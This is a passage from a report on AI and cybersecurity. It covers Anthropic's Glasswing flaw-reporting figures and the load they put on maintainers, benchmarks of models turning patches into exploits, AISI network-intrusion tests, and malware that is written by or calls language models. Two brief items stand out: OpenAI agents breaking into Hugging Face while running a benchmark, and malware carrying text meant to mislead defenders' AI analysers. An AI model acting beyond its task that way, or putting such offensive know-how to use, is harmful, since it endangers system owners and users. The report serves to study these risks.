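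Anthropic attributed the low numbers partly to timing. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it had not counted some fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that even its relatively slow reporting was adding work for people who already had too much.

The newest figures, which Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, also include findings by its other models.

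| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled in those five months, but the number without one tripled. Some of the 4,458 will prove not to be flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. But a flaw counts as fixed as soon as the maintainers release a patch, even if few users have installed it.

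The most persistent critic of these results is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent, five months into the project. By November the count had risen only to 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) said this looked like "a staggering failure".

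Anthropic's own totals were 421 fixes in September and 629 in November. Cornelißen attributes the difference from Garrity's figures to the counting methods. Garrity counted only entries marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual reports, whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Garrity's percentages are also low because they are shares of everything the models flagged, and no outside reviewer has looked at five-sixths of that. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the 12 percent in the table is a fairer measure of progress on repairs. But Garrity is right about the trend. Between the two counts, Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws, while even its own higher total of fixes rose by only 208.

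They also disagree about how many of the findings are real. Anthropic reports that outside reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they examined. Garrity doubts the figure because Anthropic has marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Anthropic's definition accounts for part of the discrepancy, because it counts any real bug as confirmed, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of the project's effect.

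### Why checking and repair became the bottleneck

A model can search thousands of programs at once, but people still do most of the work that follows. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then have to understand the flaw, design a patch and release it. For a serious flaw, this takes two weeks on average. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI.

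Several maintainers told Anthropic that they couldn't keep up with the reports, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Each report normally starts a countdown to publication, so if a project receives fifty at once, some of the flaws may become public before its maintainers have fixed them.

Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning service that used a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the service's first three weeks. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), Mozilla had more than 100 developers work for roughly two months on the version of Firefox with the 271 fixes.

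The writer, who uses the pseudonym pancake, maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs. It has more than a million lines of code, and pancake works on it alone as a hobby. In October Anthropic sent 372 reports about it at once. pancake could reproduce the problems, found no false alarms and was impressed by the reports' quality. But radare2's rules require any known vulnerability to be fixed and published within 24 hours, which one person could hardly do for 372 of them.

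Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. In May, after hours of checking, only one of five supposedly confirmed flaws proved real, and it was minor. By November Anthropic had sent another 45 reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had made public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck. Cornelißen writes that curl now accepts reports of low or medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche" of them from all sources.

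The model also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. In May, reviewers confirmed as serious only 62 percent of the 1,752 flaws it had rated that way, although in April reviewers had agreed exactly with its rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers may have an interest in playing down flaws in their own code, but they know best how people use it. Inflated ratings waste maintainers' time because they rely on severity to decide what to repair first.

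Anthropic has increasingly let maintainers check reports themselves. In April it said that contractors would validate every report before it went out, but by 22 May it had sent 1,129 reports without that check, at the maintainers' request. In October it launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects reports with proposed fixes if they ask for a scan (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. The November figure is much lower, at 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that several totals fell because many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had apparently received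 the same flaw more than once.

Holding reports back until somebody has checked them also gives others more time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In one earlier case, VulnCheck noted that another group, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers probably can too. Slower disclosure gives maintainers time to write good patches, but it leaves users exposed for longer.

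Anthropic has offered most of its help as credits for using its models. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, compared with the $4 million in cash it had donated in April. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the patch.

### Did restricted release give defenders a head start?

The growing number of unrepaired flaws suggests that defenders need more than early access to a model, because many of them could not use the extra time it gave them. It is a poor argument for an earlier public release, since the flaws existed before Anthropic found them. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, maintainers would have faced at least as large a backlog, and attackers could have used the model to search for flaws too.

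Some clearly did use it. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. These fixes protect everyone who installs them, whether or not their employers take part in Glasswing.

VulnCheck doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic had suggested. By November it had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, but exploitation would also be low if defenders had used their head start to fix the flaws before anyone could attack them. The count leaves out flaws that remain secret and those that partners fixed in their own products.

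The value of the head start depends on how long it lasted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI reserved unrestricted access for vetted researchers and partners, so ordinary users did not get the model's full capabilities.

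Anthropic soon took a similar approach. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Eighteen days later it released one, Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards it considered sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. It reserved Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for vetted users.

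Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer controls the model. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers and remove its protections. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of them Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks.

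The best models have meanwhile moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest test, a better-protected network that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could break into. AISI had switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards, so the result does not reflect what the public can do with them.

All these tests involve breaking into networks that nobody is actively defending. They do not measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in large programs, so Kimi may still be worse than Mythos Preview at the work that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview's release. If the two are close, the restriction gave defenders about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. In that time Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, but that November maintainers still had thousands of reports to deal with, and about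 31,600 possible flaws had not had an outside review. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, so holding back a future model may not give defenders much more time.

### Who decides which defenders get access

Anthropic chose the first partners, most of them large American companies. It was sensible to start with firms whose software runs on billions of machines, since their fixes reach the most people. But a fix to Firefox or Windows does not repair a flaw in software that an organisation wrote for itself. A hospital with its own booking system, for example, would need that system scanned, and in April it could use the model only if Anthropic had selected the hospital.

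In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. During those weeks, the US government decided which defenders could use models that can protect software used all over the world.

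In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be better placed to run such work. It has since widened access while staying in charge. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that customers of Claude Security could have Mythos 5 scan their code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that these customers receive the model's findings but cannot use the model directly. More organisations can therefore repair their software without each gaining a tool for attacking other people's. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger verified access scheme, to which other security teams can apply.

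## Measuring how fast AI turns a software patch into an exploit

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, and the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of the 25 N-days (vulnerabilities that already have a patch) it examined had taken a month or more to exploit. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues, who cite these cases, measured how much a language model can shorten that time. They gave Anthropic's models 39 recent patches, 18 for Firefox and 21 for Windows, and asked for a working exploit for each.

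### Eighteen fixes for Firefox

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. But Mozilla develops the browser in public, so a fix is visible in the source code before it is released to users. For these 18 fixes, the median delay between the two was 19 days.

All 18 affected the component that runs JavaScript. As in Anthropic's spring tests of Mythos Preview, the exploits ran against that component alone. Six Claude models each had three attempts per flaw. They received the public code change and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the original bug report. They first had to write a proof of concept that crashed the old version but not the repaired one. Opus 4.5 managed this for two flaws, the later Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first in about 12 minutes and 13 of the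 14 within 40 minutes.

The models then had three attempts to turn each crash into an exploit. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, Opus 4.8 two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other two models none.

Mythos Preview turned the patch into an exploit for 44 percent of the flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so for 11 percent. The gap was smaller for crashes, which they produced for 78 and 61 percent of the flaws, so most of Mythos Preview's advantage came from the last stage, turning a crash into an exploit.

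The researchers also ran each of the three best models 50 times on every flaw to measure how reliably it could cause a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. The exploit results come from three attempts per flaw, so they measure reliability less well.

### Twenty-one fixes for Windows

Windows is a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so a model must work from the compiled program. The researchers supplied material available to an outsider on the day of the patch, including the old and new versions, Microsoft's short public notice and output from standard analysis tools. The January and February 2026 flaws became public after the training data of every tested model ended, so the models could not have memorised a solution. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports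 that this was also true of the Firefox flaws.

All 21 flaws let someone who already has an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The graders ran each program from such an account on a fresh virtual machine and checked whether it gained full control. A language model then reviewed and reran the program to rule out cheating.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could each crash the system using 13 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 using 15 and Mythos Preview using 18. Only Mythos Preview produced exploits, writing eight for a success rate of 38 percent. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts but could not combine the parts it had built.

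Mythos Preview's 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in model use, or $122 each. Its eight exploits cost $15,700, or just under $2,000 each, or about $2,240 each if that total excludes the $2,200 spent on crashes. Neither total includes the work of the researchers who built the test environment, which is one reason to doubt their conclusion that a lone operator could now produce such exploits with "no specialized expertise".

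Administrators often use Microsoft's ratings of how likely a flaw is to be exploited to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one from the "unlikely" group. The ratings reflect what human attackers can do, and Xiao and colleagues think they may need to change as such models spread.

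### Hours against days

Xiao and colleagues compare these times with the seven days Autopatch typically needs to reach 90 percent of an organisation's machines. Mythos Preview produced all 18 Windows crashes in less than six hours. The researchers estimate that it would have finished all eight Windows exploits before the first machine received the update. On Firefox, the first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. The median wait for the repaired version was 19 days, so an attacker could typically have had an exploit ready more than 18 days before users could install the fix.

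These timings are optimistic. The researchers used the fastest of three attempts and timed each flaw separately, so an attacker could match the totals only by working on all the flaws at once. The timings also exclude the two hours or so that the analysis tools took to prepare the Windows files. But even an extra day would make little difference when defenders need a week.

A success rate of about 40 percent may also be enough for an attacker. A working exploit is easy to copy and can be used on every machine that still lacks the patch, so the attacker may need only one success from a month's patches. The failures matter more to a defender who uses the model to decide which patches are urgent, because someone with more time or a better model may still be able to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview could not.

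Organisations that cannot patch within days are most at risk. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners may have to wait for a maintenance window or for the manufacturer before patching. Mozilla has responded by issuing Firefox's small interim updates about weekly instead of monthly.

### What three benchmarks count as success

Anthropic tested only its own models in this study and graded the results itself. Academic researchers had published two broader benchmarks in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both, and on a third benchmark that Anthropic helped develop.

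*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs, and gives them the patch for each flaw. It scores exploitation on 16 ranked abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice with V8's usual defences switched on. In a browser, the highest ability is roughly like taking over one tab. A program checks each step using random values that change every time, so a model can't earn points just by claiming success.

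Mythos Preview reached the top for 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models could nearly always reach the faulty code, but the best of them triggered only 27 of the flaws in the main test. None reached the top in that test, though GPT-5.5 did once when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool.

Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 each on average. With three runs per flaw, the total was about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. The cost per exploited flaw is close to that of the Windows exploits and well below the $10,000 Google offers for the first working exploit of such a flaw.

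*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. (OpenAI's agents were running this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face.) Each model was given an input that triggers the flaw, so part of the work was already done. The model had one attempt and two hours to run unauthorized code and fetch a secret. Another model then checked that it had used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17 percent), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 percent) and Opus 4.6 on 15.

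Both leading models often fetched the secret through a flaw other than the patched one. Counting those cases, they were almost level, with 226 successes for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. These higher totals may be a better measure of danger, since an attacker can use any flaw that works, but the lower totals better measure what a model can do with a particular patch. Mythos Preview's lower total may be slightly too high, because only Claude judged its attempts. In two of the 58 cases where Wang and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts with those of human reviewers, Claude had accepted an exploit for the wrong flaw.

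These totals come from programs with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures success in money. It uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. The model must find the flaw in a contract without a patch to guide it and steal the funds in a simulation. The latest version contains 12 contracts that were exploited in the real world since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview emptied all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Much of that lead came from being the only model to exploit every contract, so a single contract that holds a lot of money can greatly change the ranking.

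| Test | What the model starts with | Attempts per flaw | Mythos Preview | Next-best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test | The patch | 3 at each stage | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 (Opus 4.8) |
| Anthropic's Windows test | The patch | 3 | 8 of 21 | None |
| ExploitBench | The patch | 3 | 18 of 41 | 1 of 41 (GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's tool) |
| ExploitGym | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 (GPT-5.5) |
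| SCONE-bench | The contract | 8 | 12 of 12, worth $35 million | About $20 million |

The success rates are not comparable across tests. ExploitGym's rates are low even though its defences were off, partly because models had only one attempt and partly because some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit.

### Scores since the summer

ExploitBench soon became too easy for newer models. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 78 percent on LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* leaderboard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

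OpenAI doubted that result because the model might have seen material about such well-known flaws in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39 percent on these, more than triple the 11.5 percent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 100 to 39 percent suggests that prior exposure had helped with the older flaws, though the new ones may be harder. The newer test is better evidence of progress. While working on these flaws, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit.

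The security vendor Penligent points out that a perfect score on ExploitBench does not mean the model can break into any real system, because benchmarks cannot fully reproduce the unknown configurations, unusual defences and monitoring that an attacker meets. Penligent considers the two zero-days arguably more important than the score.

Outside testers had more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, describes trials on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the tasks Irregular rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any of the seven tasks in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers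 in Testing*. In expert-led tests for OpenAI, however, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and took control of both. The experts' involvement may explain the difference, or OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened".

### Simulated break-ins

Writing an exploit is one stage of an intrusion. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test the later stages. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and starts after the attacker has gained access. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. AISI later found that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on another network, Cooling Tower,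 which no model had completed before.

GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview less fully in April than the first comparisons suggested. It also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which made the two models look equal, but the newer version of Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on harder tests of exploit writing, such as ExploitBench. The research group Epoch AI attributes some of the confusion to comparisons with an earlier version of Mythos Preview and some to tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

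On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had passed a security review and that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would do that less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

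*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9 also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The result still led the NCSC to tell organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

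### How far the results predict real attacks

None of the exploits in Anthropic's study would be a complete attack on its own. A criminal with one of the Firefox exploits would still have to lure people with unpatched browsers to a malicious page and then get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. The $2,000 average does not include the time and money needed to choose victims and gain this initial access.

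AISI acknowledges that its ranges have also lacked active defenders and security tools, and that models have not been penalised for setting off alarms. In a well-monitored company, five hours of activity would give staff several chances to notice an intruder. In a laboratory, a model can also start over after a failed exploit, but a real attacker may get only one attempt, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

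Models scored highest in tests that ran without the safeguards ordinary users face. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88 percent of them before the model had taken any action. But the researchers did not try to disguise their requests, which a criminal would do, and such filters do not constrain downloadable models like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

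Other features of the tests make the danger look smaller than it is. When given six hours per flaw instead of two, Mythos Preview was still producing new ExploitGym exploits near the end, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. A skilled attacker could also finish an exploit that a model left incomplete. Opus 4.8's near misses on Windows count as failures, but they might have saved an expert a lot of work.

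Forecasts based on such tests have so far underestimated how fast AI is improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which was also soon out of date.

The laboratory results are therefore good evidence of how soon an exploit can exist, but not of how many people will be attacked. Someone with an unrestricted model can produce an exploit for some flaws within hours of the patch, and defenders can't know whether anyone has. How often these exploits lead to break-ins depends on attackers' other options, and many attackers can still get in with a stolen password.

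Xiao and colleagues expect a more durable benefit from reducing the number of exploitable flaws than from patching faster. They recommend rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and adding defences that block whole classes of exploit. ExploitGym offers some support for this, as standard defences stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's successes. These defences also protect users before a patch exists.

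## Malware written by AI and malware that calls an AI model

Reports of "AI malware" often conflate two different things. In some cases, an AI model writes some or all of the code before the attack, and the finished program runs like any other. In others, the program contacts a language model while running on the victim's machine, and what it does next depends partly on the model's answer.

Once AI-written malware is finished, its author no longer needs the model, so closing the author's account does not disable the malware. But malware that calls an AI company's model stops working properly if the company cuts off its access. It also usually contains the instructions it sends to the model, which analysts can read.

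### Code that a model wrote

On 3 June 2026 an attacker logged in to an organisation's Windows server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. In *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the security firm Huntress describes rebuilding the script from Windows logs and concludes that a chatbot wrote it. About half an hour after running the script, the attacker started a legitimate file-transfer program often used to steal data, then searched for more shared folders. Huntress does not name the victim or say how much data the attacker took.

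AI contributed only the script for surveying the network. Attackers have had ready-made tools for that job for years, and Huntress thinks the rest of the attack followed a familiar pattern. The script's one advantage over those tools was that antivirus software, which recognises known tools by their fingerprints, has no fingerprint on file for a script written for a single attack. But the script still had to request the same information from the network, and monitoring software can detect those requests. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* reached a similar conclusion about the previous year's cases, in which AI made attacks faster and noisier but did not get them past well-run defences. Huntress sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

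Attackers used two other programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations, in attacks that Google's analysts link to Russia. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the attackers used a language model to write large amounts of harmless code whose only purpose is to make the malicious part of each program harder to notice. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Google does not name the victims, describe any losses, or say whether the added code helped either program evade a security product.

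### How analysts infer AI authorship

Nobody saw a model write these programs, so the analysts looked for signs of AI authorship in the style of the code. The Huntress script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code worked. The script still contained an example server name where the real one belonged. It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, although a programmer would normally choose one or two. It also printed its progress in several colours and produced a web page summarising the results, which an attacker would have little use for.

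Google relied on similar clues. Comments in CANFAIL explain that certain blocks of code are unused, as a model might do if asked to write filler. In a criminal group's zero-day exploit, Google found textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably" the work of AI, which is too strong. An attacker who copied a script from a forum could also forget to replace an example server name. Beginners write overcomplicated code, some careful programmers explain every line, and language models learned both habits from people. The clues are much more persuasive together than separately, but Huntress does not say how often such judgements are wrong. In one of the 2025 cases, its analysts also asked an AI whether AI had written a script. The answer is weak evidence unless somebody has tested the same model on scripts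 whose authors are known.

Analysts can also miss AI's involvement. Obvious clues remain mainly in careless work, so the known cases probably overrepresent unskilled attackers. Even when analysts correctly infer that AI was involved, they may not know how much the model contributed. It may have written the whole program or only tidied up code that a person wrote.

An AI company has better evidence when attackers use its own model, because it can examine their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes how the Iranian state group MuddyWater asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign. Google does not believe the criminals behind the zero-day exploit used Gemini, so it had no such record and based its "high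 confidence" that AI was involved on the exploit's structure and content.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

When a program contains a request to a language model, analysts do not need stylistic clues to tell that it involves AI. They still need to establish how much the model contributes and whether anyone has used the program against a real target.

LAMEHUG is the clearest case of real use. On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). They came from a hacked account, appeared to be from a ministry official and carried LAMEHUG in an attachment. The program gathers basic information about a computer, searches three common folders for documents and sends what it finds to the attackers, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*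 (2025) by SSSCIP, the state agency that runs CERT-UA. CERT-UA links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence.

Google had identified LAMEHUG that June and calls it PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as the first malware the group had seen querying a language model in a live operation. LAMEHUG sends a written description of each task to Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely available model hosted on Hugging Face, and runs the returned commands without checking them. The commands collect system details and copy files, which malware has long been able to do without AI. Neither Google nor SSSCIP says how many computers LAMEHUG reached or which documents it took.

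QUIETVAULT, which Google also saw in real operations, steals the digital keys that software developers use to log in to code-sharing services. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. Because it uses the victim's tools, cutting off an attacker's account would not help.

PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment when Google found it in early June 2025. The malware was designed to evade antivirus software by having Gemini rewrite its code, and one version was supposed to do this every hour. In the samples Google examined, the author had switched off the function that would install the new code, and the program could not break into a device or a network. Its file names suggest a criminal hoping to trick a wide range of people for money, but Google did not identify the author. Google disabled the accounts involved and used its findings to make Gemini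 better at refusing such requests.

Another program, HONESTCUE, uses Gemini to write the code that downloads more malware. Google first saw it in September 2025 and suspects that one person or a small group with limited skills was testing the idea. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE in February 2026 and reported that Google had seen no experimental AI technique that fundamentally changed the threat.

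PROMPTSPY is an Android program that the Slovak security firm ESET (2026) announced that same month. It imitates a bank's app, apparently to deceive people in Argentina, and lets the attackers see and control the phone remotely. None of that requires AI. Gemini has a minor role in helping to keep the app from being closed. The taps needed for this differ from phone to phone, so PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives directions for that device. This could let it work on many more phone models than a program with fixed instructions.

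ESET had not detected PROMPTSPY on any device its products monitor, and thought it might be a proof of concept. The samples came from VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. ESET traced three samples of an earlier version to uploads from Hong Kong in January, and four of the newer version to uploads from Argentina in February. An upload does not show whether the uploader was a victim, a researcher or the malware's author.

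In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group gave a more worrying account of PROMPTSPY. ESET had written that the program's instructions to the model were fixed, but Google found that a separate part of the program supplied the goal. Google inferred that the author had meant to give Gemini other tasks on the phone as well, and therefore treats PROMPTSPY as a sign of a move towards autonomous attacks. It bases this judgement on the program's design and does not describe a victim either. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and reported that no app in its official store contained PROMPTSPY.

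### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a freely downloadable OpenAI model to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied some of them and encrypted others. ESET had found it on VirusTotal and knew only that somebody in the United States had uploaded it.

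Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, and several colleagues had built PromptLock to study whether such an attack was feasible. They had uploaded it during their final tests, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET discovered that the team had built it two days after the announcement, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school. ESET's public correction is dated 3 September, a week after the announcement.

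ESET (2025) stated that it had not seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But CyberScoop later summarised the claim as ransomware found "in the wild", a phrase that normally means criminals are using it. Raz told CyberScoop that this framing had helped to make the coverage so widespread. ESET stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible if it refers to what the program can do, but many readers will have assumed that PromptLock had victims.

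Some later reports on PromptLock left out the correction. Two months later, Google's November 2025 report listed PromptLock in a table of five malware programs with new AI features, calling it an experimental proof of concept but not mentioning the university. When ESET announced PROMPTSPY in February 2026, it again cited PromptLock as the first case of AI-driven ransomware without saying who had made it. A count of AI malware based on such reports will include a student's research project, possibly more than once.

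The same Google table shows how such lists mix different kinds of program. It marks three of the five programs as seen in real operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contains text intended to mislead the AI systems that defenders use to examine suspicious files, but it does not call a model to carry out its attack. Of the five, Google had seen only LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT both call a model and attack real targets.

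With PromptLock, the NYU team showed in the laboratory that a free model on rented hardware could carry out a ransomware attack without human help, from searching the files to writing a personalised ransom note. Raz said that none of the major antivirus programs recognised the PromptLock file when the team uploaded it. The researchers have withheld much of the supporting material so that criminals cannot use it.

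| Program | Found by | Apparent target | What AI contributed | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script of June 2026 | Huntress | One unnamed organisation | Wrote the script that surveyed the network | Used in an intrusion with apparent data theft |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Ukrainian organisations | Wrote decoy code | Used in operations; damage not public |
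| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | CERT-UA and Google Threat Intelligence Group | Ukrainian government and defence | Writes commands during the attack | Used in operations; losses not public |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Unclear | Meant to rewrite the program | Experiment |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET | Bank customers in Argentina | Directs taps that keep the app open | No confirmed victim |
| PromptLock | ESET | None | Writes the attack scripts | University prototype |

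### Using AI to work out what a program does

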